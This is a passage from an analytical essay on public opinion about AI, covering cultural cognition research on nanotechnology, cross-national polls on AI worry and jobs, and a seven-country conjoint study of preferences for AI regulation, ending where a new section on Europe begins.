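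If cultural cognition is right, people's attitudes to regulation partly determine how risky they think AI is, whereas the third link of the chain assumes that they judge the risk first and then decide how much regulation they want. In Kahan's account, individualists dismiss a danger because admitting it would justify restrictions on business. A correlation between perceived risk and support for regulation could arise either way.

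### Experiments with nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, the making of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, was a good test of this theory because few people knew much about it. In December 2006, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, surveyed about 1,850 Americans, 81% of whom had heard little or nothing about it. They measured each person's worldview with 30 questions. About 1,500 people then read only a short description of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on its possible benefits, such as lighter materials and better treatments for disease, and one on its possible risks, such as harm from breathing in the particles. Everyone then rated nanotechnology from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks).

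| Worldview | Description only | With balanced information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |

Reading two paragraphs of information about nanotechnology did not change people's average opinion of it, but it moved people with different worldviews in opposite directions. Worldview made no significant difference among those who read only a description. Among those who read the two paragraphs, hierarchical individualists rated nanotechnology about a quarter of a point more favorably than egalitarian communitarians did. Most of the division was between individualists and communitarians, since both communitarian groups became more worried.

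These shifts are small on a four-point scale. The informed group had only about 90 people for each of the four worldviews, and the researchers used one-sided tests. Random assignment shows that the paragraphs caused the split, but worldview was not randomly assigned, so something else associated with individualism could explain the direction in which people moved.

Heavy users of AI tend to like it, but the same survey suggests that using it may not be the reason. Among people who had heard at least something about nanotechnology, 81% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the others. The people who had heard of it were also less worried than others about nuclear power, mad cow disease, private gun ownership and gay marriage, and knowing about nanotechnology can't have reduced those worries. Individualists, men and the well educated were the most likely to have heard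 of nanotechnology. Kahan's explanation, in a press release, Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), was that people who are enthusiastic about technology learn about new technologies before others do.

Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008), in *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility*, then asked whether it matters who makes the argument. In the summer of 2007 they gave about 400 people a description of nanotechnology and another 400 the same description with two short arguments, one for suspending its development until scientists had studied the risks and one for continuing it in the meantime. As before, the arguments drove individualists and communitarians apart. The gap that opened between hierarchists and egalitarians was not statistically significant.

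A further 800 people read the same arguments attributed to fictional university experts, each with a photograph and a list of books. One had written *The War on American Manhood*, and another *People Before Profit! Fixing Corporate America*. When the egalitarian expert argued for suspending nanotechnology and the hierarchical one for continuing it, hierarchist and egalitarian readers moved further apart. When the experts swapped sides, egalitarians ended up more favourable to nanotechnology than hierarchists. The gap nearly disappeared when people were equally likely to see either kind of expert on either side.

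This suggests that people's views on AI depend less on their worldviews than on which side people like them seem to take. The public would have less reason to split along cultural lines if it saw entrepreneurs, union leaders, priests and scientists arguing on both sides than if it saw only entrepreneurs defending AI.

The project's third experiment varied which use of nanotechnology people had in mind. Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, report that when researchers stressed consumer goods, individualists saw more benefit and egalitarians and communitarians saw more risk. Stressing its use to monitor pollution had the opposite effect. A use that combined business with a clean environment did not please everybody, though the researchers had hoped it would. Describing nanotechnology as protection against something alarming, such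 as arsenic in groundwater or a biological attack, made people think nanotechnology itself was riskier, apparently because their fear of the threat spread to the remedy.

### Worldviews and opinions of AI

Nanotechnology was obscure in 2006, while by the mid-2020s most people had heard of AI and many had used it, so the nanotechnology experiments are at best an analogy. Studies of AI itself have mostly been surveys. In 2023, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues studied what influences attitudes to the adoption and regulation of AI. Flanders and Nungsari report that they found individualism, egalitarianism, general risk aversion and scepticism about technology all play a part. The study dates from the start of the chatbot era, and it matters here mainly because it treats cultural worldviews and general attitudes to technology as separate influences. An individualist, for example, may doubt that technology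 improves life.

Rice and Wu (2025) surveyed a much larger sample of 32,330 people in 20 economies. Flanders and Nungsari report that support for science was again associated with opinions of AI, as were awareness of AI, education, religiosity, following science news and trust in institutions. Most of these had small effects on individuals, and economies differed. The link between support for science and opinions of AI has therefore appeared in two large cross-national surveys, which makes it less likely that the numbering of questions in one of them produced it.

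*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) sorted 5,255 Americans into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI's risks. The groups also differed in how much they worried about road safety, and the paper treats this as support for cultural theory, arguing that one worldview lies behind both worries. A simpler explanation is that some people worry more than others about most things, so they would report more concern about both AI and bad drivers whatever kind of society they preferred. Worry about different dangers supports cultural theory only if it follows the pattern the theory predicts, with egalitarians worried about industry and hierarchists about disorder.

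Political ideology, which is related to worldview, also seems to matter less for opinions of AI than one might expect. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of what rules the public wants, found that opinions depend mainly on how risky, unpredictable and personally relevant people find AI.

### How much worldviews explain

The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that the psychometric paradigm explains averages better than individuals, and he made a similar criticism of cultural theory. He argued that worldview scales account for only a small share of the differences in how risky people think things are, so worldviews can't be the main source of those differences.

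Figures from the nanotechnology experiments support him. Braman and colleagues calculated how much each characteristic contributed to people's concern after they had read the arguments, holding the other characteristics constant. Squaring these numbers gives the share of variation in concern that each accounts for by itself, which is about 0.2% for each of the two worldview scales, 6% for prior knowledge of nanotechnology and 7% for fear of environmental dangers such as global warming and nuclear power.

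Defenders of the theory can object that controlling for fear of environmental dangers understates the influence of worldviews. They argue that egalitarian values make people fear these dangers, which in turn makes them wary of nanotechnology. A study that controlled for lung damage would similarly understate the harm of smoking. The objection is reasonable, but the differences are modest even without this control. After reading the arguments, communitarians and individualists were 0.19 points apart on a six-point scale.

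An influence can account for little of the variation between individuals and still matter politically. Flanders and Nungsari, for example, sorted their respondents into 11 types using 243 questions about values and social position, none of them about AI. The share favourable to AI ranged from 49.1% among "religious social traditionalists" to 62.2% among "secular private-choice individualists", a 13-point gap that is large enough to decide a referendum. Yet type accounts for only 0.7% of the variation in individual opinions, because every type contains large numbers of people on both sides.

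The 0.7% figure is also new evidence for Sjöberg's position, since the types draw on far more questions than Douglas's theory or Kahan's scales do. Sorting people into types discards information, so the figure understates how much their values could predict. Even so, these data show no distinct cultural group of AI enthusiasts.

Science optimism explains more of the variation by the same measure. For an answer that 61% of people give, a difference of 14.3 points per standard deviation corresponds to roughly 9% of the variation (0.143² divided by 0.61 × 0.39), and the 8-point difference in the mixed group of countries corresponds to roughly 3%. So even where it works best, the best single predictor found so far leaves more than nine-tenths of the differences between individuals unexplained. Some of the remainder is noise, since people answer a yes-or-no question about humanity's future somewhat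 haphazardly. Feelings probably account for some of it too, since Kahan, Slovic and colleagues concluded in *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* that opinions of nanotechnology's risks were "largely affect driven".

In Kahan's second experiment, worldviews predicted little about opinions of nanotechnology until people heard experts they saw as like themselves take sides. A survey taken before that happens will find, as Sjöberg argues, that worldviews explain only a small share of the variation in opinion. The experiment suggests that this share could grow if parties, churches or unions adopt firm and opposing positions on AI, even if people's values and the evidence about AI's dangers stay the same.

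## Why publics in some countries worry more about AI

Values and worldviews explain little of why one person likes AI and another doesn't. Differences between national averages are easier to see, and commentators often attribute them to temperament, describing the East as hopeful and the West as anxious. If expecting progress makes people see less danger in AI, people in more hopeful countries should worry less about it. Testing this requires consistent survey results on which countries worry, but in September 2026 the results of two large surveys seemed to conflict for nearly every country.

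### Two polls of 37 countries

On 17 September, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a survey of 37 countries that found pessimism about AI's effects on jobs and inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Five days later, the polling company Gallup published another survey of 37 countries, run with Microsoft, that found more optimism than concern about AI (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*).

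Pew asked people in 37 countries whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in their country over the next 20 years. According to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), the median shares across the 37 countries were 46% expecting fewer jobs, 9% expecting more, 13% expecting little difference and 25% unsure. People who expected fewer jobs outnumbered those who expected more in 34 of the countries.

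In a Gallup poll, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In 25 countries, most adults who were aware of AI thought it would improve their daily lives, and in 18, most thought it would be good for their country.

These results are compatible. If both organisations had polled the same 37 countries, at least 31 would have shown both patterns. Someone can expect AI to destroy jobs and still enjoy using it, perhaps because they have other people's jobs in mind. Gallup's figures offer some support for this explanation, since the countries where most people expected a better daily life outnumbered by seven those where most expected a better future for the nation.

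Pew also asked a question much closer to Gallup's, and the results of those two questions do conflict. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Across the countries surveyed, a median of 37% were mainly concerned and 41% felt both equally. According to TechSpot, Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned.

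### How the questions produce the difference

Gallup had tested a question like Pew's and dropped it. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho) describes interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025. When interviewers asked whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried about the future, many refused to choose. One Indian woman called herself 70% hopeful and 30% worried. A South African man was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's 15th employee, but he was uneasy about jobs and feared that AI would kill people because it knew their weaknesses. Gallup therefore asked a separate yes-or-no question about each feeling, such as happiness, sadness or worry.

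When good and bad feelings are covered by separate questions, the same person can say yes to both. The table below shows an invented public of 100 people. Each row gives the number who would say yes to at least one good feeling and to at least one bad one.

| Answer to Pew's question | People | Report a good feeling | Report a bad feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly excited | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| Equally excited and concerned | 45 | 40 | 28 |
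| Mainly concerned | 40 | 20 | 39 |
| Everyone | 100 | 75 | 70 |

A pollster using Pew's question would report that concern beats excitement by 40 to 15, while one using yes-or-no questions would report that good feelings beat bad ones by 75 to 70. Half of the mainly concerned people also have something good to say about AI, which Pew's question does not record. Yes-or-no questions count a faint hope the same as a serious fear. The results also depend on which feelings are listed, since a question about sadness will probably pick up few complaints about chatbots.

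Gallup and Pew also prompted people to think about different things. Lau and Nugroho found that an abstract definition of AI confused people, so Gallup defined it by common uses, such as writing text, making images and answering questions, and named tools familiar in each country. Pew asked about jobs across the whole economy 20 years ahead. People are likely to feel better about AI just after hearing the name of a chatbot than just after thinking about the future of jobs.

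Gallup also asked the attitude questions only of people who had heard of AI, so a majority in its results may be a minority of all adults. As in the World Values Survey, this matters most in poorer countries, where fewer people have heard of AI.

### What a middle answer hides

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), Max Roser of Our World in Data compares five recent American surveys on AI to see how much wording matters. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. When pollsters offer a middle answer, many people choose it and few report a positive view. In the Pew and Gallup surveys that included a middle option, only 9% of Americans chose the positive answer.

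Americans are so much more concerned than excited about AI that changing the question's wording would not reverse the result. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. It alternated the order of the excited and concerned answers and always put the middle one last. It found that 52% were mainly concerned, 9% were mainly excited and 37% were equally both. Even if there had been no middle answer and all of that 37% had picked excitement, concern would still have led by 52% to 46%.

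In most countries, the middle group, who are equally concerned and excited, is large enough to change which feeling is more common. Suppose 16% of people in the median country are mainly excited, as *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reported for Pew's 25-country survey a year earlier. Excitement would then overtake concern if more than about three-quarters of the 41% in the middle leaned towards excitement, which is a large share but not an impossible one. So most Americans are worried on any reasonable wording, while the result in a typical country depends heavily on which answers the poll offers.

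### Where the gap survives

Surveys that word their questions differently agree more on which countries are more worried than on how many people are worried. Gallup found optimism globally but high levels of worry in Western countries. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports that Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West" because wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. Pew also found that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries.

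Public First, a British research company, polled people in 15 countries in 2026 on whether AI would make society better or worse. According to GZERO Media (2026), the United States and Canada had the highest net share of negative answers, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigeria had the highest net share of positive answers, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil.

In the 2026 Ipsos AI Monitor, a survey of 32 countries, 49% of respondents agreed that AI's benefits for society outweigh its environmental costs, and 66% expected AI to change their daily lives profoundly within three to five years (Ipsos, 2026). People in English-speaking countries and Western Europe were more likely to disagree with the statement about environmental costs (Ipsos, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, 2026).

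The AI Index, Stanford University's yearly review of the field, also describes Southeast Asian countries as among the most optimistic. *Public Opinion*, a chapter of the 2026 edition, reports that 59% of people worldwide saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products in 2025, while 52% said the products made them nervous. But these figures come from earlier Ipsos surveys, so they add no independent evidence to the Ipsos results.

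The gap between rich Western countries and much of the rest of the world appears in a forced choice, in yes-or-no questions and in agree-or-disagree statements, so it is probably real. Its size is much less certain, and so is its cause, because rich and poor countries differ in many ways at once.

### Income and the hope of catching up

The most common explanation is that people in poorer countries have more to gain. A Nigerian may see AI as a way to get medical advice where there are few doctors, while a Canadian who already has a doctor may worry about losing a job. GZERO Media reports that respondents in developing countries often linked their optimism to economic growth. This would be the second route to tolerance, in which people accept more risk because they expect a larger benefit.

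Pew's results on jobs seem to support this. Nigeria was the only country where more people expected AI to create jobs than to destroy them, by 27% to 26%. The share expecting fewer jobs was much higher in Australia and South Korea, at 76%, and in the United States, at 71%.

Much of the gap between the median country, where 46% expected fewer jobs, and the United States, where 71% did, reflects uncertainty. A quarter of people in the median country were unsure, and "not sure" was the most common answer in Thailand and the Philippines. Among people in the median country who gave a definite answer, roughly 68% expected fewer jobs (46 out of 46 + 13 + 9), although the American share would also rise if the unsure were left out. TechSpot reports that richer and better-educated people in middle-income countries more often expected job losses, largely because the others more often had no view. Lower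 expectations of job losses therefore don't necessarily mean that a public accepts the risk.

The hope of catching up also has little to do with expecting more equality at home. In every country Pew surveyed, more people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it, according to АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news summary of the survey. Pakistan had the largest share expecting a narrower gap, at 24%. If people in poorer countries are optimistic, it must be more because they expect their country to gain than because they expect everyone to share the gains.

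Brazil is hard to fit into any explanation based on income. In Public First's 15-country survey, Brazilians were among the most positive about AI's effect on society, but in Pew's survey, 52% were mainly concerned about AI in daily life, the same share as in the United States. Brazilians may well expect AI to benefit the country and still dislike its effects on their daily lives. Ranking countries by either question alone would misplace Brazil.

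### Jobs that AI could take

Rich countries employ more people in offices, and chatbots are better at office tasks such as writing emails than at manual work such as bricklaying. If people judge AI by the threat to their own work, countries with more office workers should worry more. TechSpot suggests this as the likely reason for the gap in job fears. It would also explain why educated people in middle-income countries are more pessimistic than others there.

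The explanation does not fit northern Europe well. The International Social Survey Programme asked adults in 29 countries how worried they were that machines, computer programs and AI would take over many human jobs within ten years. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports that about 60% were worried on average, and 68% in the United States. Only about 43% were worried in Finland, near the bottom, though it is a rich country with plenty of office work. The Philippines was near the top, at about 82%.

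The Filipino result is also compatible with Pew's, where the most common Filipino answer about jobs was "not sure". Pew asked for a forecast, while the social survey measured worry. A Filipino call-centre worker who has no idea whether AI will take their job has good reason to worry about it.

In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (2024), Dong, Conway and colleagues asked 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. People feared AI more in an occupation when they thought the work needed qualities, such as warmth or fairness, that AI could not have. Countries differ in which qualities people expect of a judge or a care worker and in how far they think AI can have them, and the researchers used these differences to predict how fear varied between countries.

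Average fear of AI was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China. Neither income nor an East-West divide explains that order. Indian respondents were hopeful about society in Public First's poll, but were among the most fearful of machines serving as judges. Explaining fear by people's expectations has an advantage over explaining it by income, because it starts from individuals and builds up to countries. However, it does not explain why expectations differ between countries.

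### Age

Older people are more often concerned about AI in daily life, and rich countries have older populations. Multiplying the difference in two countries' shares of older people by the difference in concern between old and young gives an estimate of how much age structure contributes to the gap between them. If 55% of adults are over 50 in one country and 30% in another, and people over 50 are 15 points more likely to be concerned, age structure accounts for a gap of about 4 points (0.25 × 15). The gap in concern between the United States and Pew's median country was 15 points.

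Age cannot explain any of the gap in job fears. In several of Pew's countries, people aged 18 to 34 were the most likely to expect job losses, so other things being equal, countries with older populations should be less pessimistic about jobs. But the rich, ageing countries were more pessimistic.

### Trust in the state and the news

People might worry less where they trust the government to keep AI under control. Brauner and colleagues speculated that this was why their Chinese participants liked AI. But in the 24 countries that Flanders and Nungsari analysed, confidence in government was sometimes associated with a less favourable view of AI.

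Singapore, whose citizens report unusually high trust in their government, does not clearly support the idea that trust reduces worry either. In YouGov's *AI's rise sparks more caution than optimism across 17 markets*, 27% of Singaporeans described themselves as cautious about AI's role over the next decade, against 22% across all 17 markets. Trust may still matter in a different way, since someone who believes that inspectors are competent can be cautious about AI without being worried by it. None of these surveys measures how many people are cautious but not worried.

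News coverage may also explain some of the difference between countries. In Public First's poll, many respondents named AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety, and most of them can only have encountered such an AI in the news or in films. American politicians and newspapers spent much of 2026 discussing AI catastrophe and data centres. If hearing a lot about AI caused worry, the countries that hear the most about it should worry the most.

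In Pew's figures, the countries where the most people had heard a lot about AI were mostly not the most worried about it. According to АПН, more than half the public had heard or read a lot about AI in Japan, Germany, France, Australia, Singapore, Sweden, the Netherlands, Britain and Italy. Concern was highest in Australia (53%), the United States and Brazil (52% each) and Canada (50%), so only Australia is in both groups. In the United States and Canada, 48% and 47% had heard or read a lot about AI, smaller shares than in Japan.

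Individuals may still differ in the expected way, as they did for optimism and rules in the example of the invented countries Arden and Belmar. TechSpot reports that people who know more about AI are more concerned about its effect on jobs. The tone of the coverage could also matter, but none of the surveys recorded whether people had been reading about cancer scans or mass layoffs.

### Answering habits and samples

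Part of the gap could come from how people answer surveys. Some respondents tend to agree with almost any statement, a habit called acquiescence that is more common in some countries than in others. In responses to Ipsos's statements, this habit can make a public seem both more excited and more nervous about AI than it is, so a ranking based on excitement alone would place that country too high. Subtracting the nervous share from the excited share removes this effect if the habit inflates both equally. Gallup's yes-or-no questions have the same weakness.

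Pew's question has a different weakness. Its answers exclude each other, so respondents cannot agree with everything, but people in some countries choose middle answers more often than people in others. In studies of survey answers, for example, Japanese respondents have often chosen midpoints more than Americans have. This habit would lower both the excited and the concerned shares and make a public look calm. The two kinds of question have opposite weaknesses, yet both show more worry in the West, so answering habits probably do not create the gap, though they could change its size.

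Ipsos interviews mostly online, and in many middle-income countries online panels contain too many people who are urban, educated and well off. Educated people tend to view AI more favourably, so these panels would exaggerate enthusiasm. But Pew found that educated people in such countries more often expect job losses, so the panels would also exaggerate fear for jobs. Ipsos's findings of optimism in India and Indonesia are therefore less reliable than similar findings in countries where nearly everyone is online.

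### An inherited culture of optimism

In the four religious-traditional countries in the World Values Survey, the popularity of AI has no clear link to belief in science. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that a country has long believed in progress and carried that belief over to AI.

Opinion about AI has also changed faster than an inherited culture could. Ipsos found that in 17 of the 28 countries it surveyed in both 2025 and 2026, people had become less likely to think AI brings more benefits than drawbacks. The declines were only a few points, so culture could still set the starting point from which opinion moves. But nobody has measured culture separately in these surveys, and the word is a convenient label for whatever income, jobs and age fail to explain.

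### Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Many of the hopeful Asian countries in these polls, such as India and Vietnam, are also much poorer than the West, so comparing East and West mixes up the effects of region and wealth. Japan, South Korea and Singapore help separate the two because they are as rich as Western Europe. Their publics should resemble Vietnam's if Asian culture makes people hopeful, and France's if wealth makes people anxious.

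South Koreans fit neither. In their answers to Pew, they are among the most pessimistic people in the world about the economy and among the most positive about AI in daily life. The figures shown here, for South Korea and three Western countries, are as АПН reports them.

| Country | Expect fewer jobs | Expect a wider gap between rich and poor | AI in daily life |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 76% | 54% | 21% mainly excited |
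| Australia | 76% | 52% | 53% mainly concerned |
| United States | 71% | 46% | 52% mainly concerned |
| Canada | 61% | 41% | 50% mainly concerned |

No public was more likely than South Korea's to expect a wider gap between rich and poor. Yet АПН lists South Korea among the few countries where more people are mainly excited than mainly concerned, along with Israel, Ghana, Nigeria and Bangladesh. TechSpot lists only Israel, possibly because the other leads are too small to be statistically reliable. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* names South Korea and Israel as the two exceptions in Pew's 2025 survey, where concern generally outweighed excitement. АПН's figures imply that more than half of South Koreans chose the middle answer or gave none, so "optimistic" describes them poorly.

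Japan's comfort with machines is better established. Bautista and colleagues found that people in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable than others with riding in a driverless car and being operated on by a robot. Japan was also among the least fearful countries in the study of six occupations. These results concern accepting a machine in a particular role, so they are only weak evidence of whether Japanese people expect AI to improve the world.

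In YouGov's 17-market survey, Singapore and Indonesia leaned towards caution. Indonesia had the largest cautious share at 34%, one point ahead of Poland, while Hong Kong was the most optimistic at 33%. The Philippines showed the highest concern on all three AI questions in the International Social Survey Programme. A single label for Asia is therefore almost useless for predicting attitudes in Hong Kong, Indonesia, the Philippines or South Korea. The label "anxious West" is somewhat more useful, since people in North America and Western Europe are worried in most of these surveys, but Finland is a clear exception on jobs.

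### How much a person's country matters

The International Social Survey Programme can be used to measure directly how much countries matter. About 42,000 adults answered each of its three questions on a scale from 0 to 10, and Bautista and colleagues counted answers of 3 or less as uncomfortable. On average across the 29 countries, 57% were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car, and about half with an operation performed by a robot.

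They then estimated how much of the variation in each answer lies between countries and how much lies between people in the same country. The measure is the intraclass correlation, which for a yes-or-no outcome is usually

ICC = σ² / (σ² + π²/3)

Here σ² is the variance between countries, measured in log-odds, and π²/3, about 3.29, is the variance the model assigns to individuals. If all countries were alike, σ² and the ICC would both be zero. The ICC was about 5 to 7% for the three questions, so more than 93% of the variation was between people in the same country.

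Even if little of the variance is between countries, their averages can differ a lot, as with Flanders and Nungsari's 11 types of people. An ICC of 6% implies that σ is about 0.46. If 60% of people in the typical country worry about jobs, the figure would be 49% in a country one standard deviation below and 70% in a country one above. Finland, at 43%, and the Philippines, at 82%, are more than one standard deviation from the typical country.

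A national average is still a poor guide to any one person. If random Americans were paired with random people from a country where 60% are worried about AI, both or neither would be worried in 54% of pairs, only the American in 27%, and only the other person in 19%. Even if Filipinos were paired with Finns, only the Finn would be worried in about one pair in 13.

The estimate that 5 to 7% of the variation lies between countries could be too low or too high. The 29 countries are mostly European and mostly rich. They include the Philippines, India and South Africa but not Nigeria, Brazil or Indonesia, and a wider list would probably raise the share. Random error in people's answers also makes the share look smaller than it is, because it counts as variation between individuals. However, fieldwork ran from late 2022 to early 2026, while chatbots were becoming widely used, so some of the apparent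 difference between countries may be a difference between years.

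## Who wants AI regulated, and how strictly

A public that is hopeful about AI can still strongly support regulating it. In a seven-country survey in December 2025, Chinese respondents were the most inclined to see AI as an opportunity, and they also agreed most strongly, on average, that it requires regulation. This would be unexpected if worry about AI determined how strongly people want it regulated.

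The political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg ran that survey and reported it in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to rate their agreement with the statement "AI requires regulation" from 1 to 7. The overall average was 5.3, and every country averaged above the neutral midpoint of 4. But the statement is easy to agree with, because it mentions no downside and leaves open who would regulate AI and for what purpose. Lundgren and Tallberg therefore added a conjoint experiment on what the regulation should look like.

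### A choice between two proposals

Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI: three about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. A short text before each set described what AI might do for good and ill in that area. One pair looked like this:

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The regulation would strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
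| Who would develop it | government authorities | technology firms |
| It would regulate AI at the | national level | international level |

Respondents chose one proposal and then rated both. Across the seven countries, the choices fit a simple formula:

W = 43.7 + 12.5S − 2.9F + 2.9I

W is a proposal's win rate, in percent. S is 1 if the proposal aims at safety and 0 if it aims at innovation. F is 1 if technology firms would develop the rules and 0 if governments would. I is 1 for international rules and 0 for national ones. Proposal 1 therefore wins about 56% of its contests (43.7 + 12.5) and Proposal 2 about 44% (43.7 − 2.9 + 2.9).

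Those results are averages against all possible rival proposals, including ones with the same purpose. If the effects add up, about 61% of people would choose Proposal 1 over Proposal 2. Proposal 1's safety aim accounts for nearly all of that lead, since purpose mattered about four times as much as either of the other features.

The 12-point preference for proposals aimed at safety is clear but not overwhelming. Respondents chose the first proposal listed 56% of the time, so being listed first helped a proposal almost as much as aiming at safety did. The order cannot bias the result, because safety was equally likely to appear in either position, but its effect shows that many people chose casually. About 39% of respondents also failed an attention check, which told them to ignore a question about their news sources and tick only radio and TikTok. Those who passed had slightly stronger preferences.

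The preference for safety hardly varied with the use of AI. It was 12 points for the workplace, 12 for policing and 14 for warfare, although AI can do much more harm in warfare than in the workplace. The German ratings of 71 statements about AI showed that people can tell such uses apart. Perhaps respondents were expressing a general attitude to AI, or the phrase "people's safety against AI harms" appeals to them whatever the subject.

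A survey with different wording found the opposite. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* (2026) describes an Ipsos survey with Google that asked respondents to choose between using AI innovation to advance science, medicine and other fields and using regulation to protect industries that AI may affect. They chose innovation by 58% to 41%. The innovation option offered medical progress, while the regulation option offered protection for industries rather than people. Google also has an interest in the answer. The two surveys are compatible if people care about human welfare and back whichever option mentions it. In that case, neither survey shows how much medical progress people would give up for safety.

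### Wanting rules without wanting caution

The countries differed much more over what regulation is for than over whether AI needs it. The last three columns of this table show by how many percentage points people favoured safety over innovation, governments over firms, and international over national rules. A minus sign means they favoured the second option.

| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Safety | Government | International |
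|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | 1.3 | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 5.40 | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Germany | 5.30 | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 14.2 | −3.0 | 7.0 |
| India | 4.77 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.4 |

The preferences for safety in China (p = 0.072) and India narrowly missed statistical significance. Both became significant when the researchers dropped the survey weights, which in India made some respondents with little schooling each count as much as 17 average respondents. The size of the effect matters more than its statistical significance. China's estimate has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, which rules out a preference for safety larger than about 3 points, whereas the British preference is 22 points.

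Support for AI regulation is almost equal in China and Britain, but people in the two countries want different things from it. Each country's formula predicts how often people would choose a given set of rules over an alternative. In China, they would choose national rules written by the government to promote innovation in 57% of the comparisons that include them, and national rules written by firms to protect safety in 47%. In Britain, the figures would be 40% and 57%. Chinese respondents cared most about who regulates, while British respondents cared most about the purpose of the rules.

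People who agree that AI requires regulation may want the state to slow it down, speed it up, or make sure that the gains go to the right people. Widespread agreement is therefore not evidence that a public has a low tolerance for AI risk.

Chinese respondents rated every proposal more highly than others did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to a habit in how they answer surveys rather than to greater enthusiasm. Their answers on whether AI requires regulation also varied much less than those in other countries, which suggests that many agreed mildly and few agreed strongly or disagreed. The same habit could have lifted China to the top of the first column, so its lead over Britain means little. The choice between proposals avoids this problem because nobody can favour both. People in an authoritarian state might also hesitate to say they prefer firms to the government, even in an anonymous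 survey, but they have less obvious reason to hide a preference for safety.

The preference for safety may be weak in China and India because both countries have large AI industries and are still catching up economically, so their publics give more weight to growth. Yet Brazil and South Africa are in the same World Bank income group as China, and respondents there preferred safety by 9 and 14 points. Alternatively, Chinese respondents may expect the government to keep AI safe whatever the stated purpose of its rules, in which case they would lose little by choosing innovation.

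Support for regulation rose with both education and income. But, like the Chinese public, an elite group with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs had a weaker preference for safety over innovation. It was 8.5 points weaker than among people with none of these advantages, while the elite's preference for governments over firms was 8.6 points stronger. Part of this may reflect differences between countries, because 48% of the Indian respondents and 35% of the Chinese ones had high incomes by local standards, against about 13% in Britain, Germany and the United States. An elite group drawn from all seven countries probably contains many Chinese and Indian respondents, whose preference for safety is weak anyway.

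### What perceived risk predicts

People who see more danger in AI want more regulation, though the relation is not linear. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to society and grouped the answers as opportunity, risk or neither. Compared with people who saw AI as an opportunity, those who saw it as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on support for regulation and those who saw it as neither scored 0.21 points lower, with age, education, income, country and several attitudes held constant.

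The people who want regulation least are those who are neutral about AI, not the optimists. Some of them may not care about AI and so have no reason to want rules for it. Others may tick the middle box on every question. That habit alone would make the group look reluctant, because the middle box on the regulation question is a 4, well below the average of 5.3.

The correlation between perceived risk and support for regulation was only 0.11, or about 1% of the variation, partly because the relation is not a straight line. The 0.63-point gap between the risk-minded and the opportunity-minded is more informative, though some demographic gaps were about as large. People over 65 scored 0.60 points higher than those under 35, and people with higher education scored 0.66 points higher than those with little education. Political ideology, trust in government and trust in technology firms made no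 significant difference.

Perceived risk better predicts what people want regulation to do. Respondents preferred safety over innovation more strongly if they saw AI as a risk, found its consequences unpredictable or expected it to affect them badly. Yet people who found AI unpredictable were, if anything, slightly less likely to say that it requires regulation, with a correlation of −0.07. Perhaps some doubted that rules could control something so hard to foresee. A pollster who asked only whether AI should be regulated would miss their preference for safety.

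The researchers randomly assigned the features of the proposals but not respondents' views of AI's dangers, so these comparisons show only correlations. They also pool seven countries that differ in both risk perception and preference for safety. Suppose Chinese respondents made up a quarter of those who see AI as an opportunity and a twentieth of those who see it as a risk. Chinese respondents prefer safety by 1.3 points, and those in the other six countries by an average of 14.4. The group that sees AI as a risk would then prefer safety by 2.6 points more than the other group, even if perceived risk made no difference within any country. Lundgren and Tallberg report a substantial gap, so differences between countries probably explain only part of it.

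### Fears and rules in Europe

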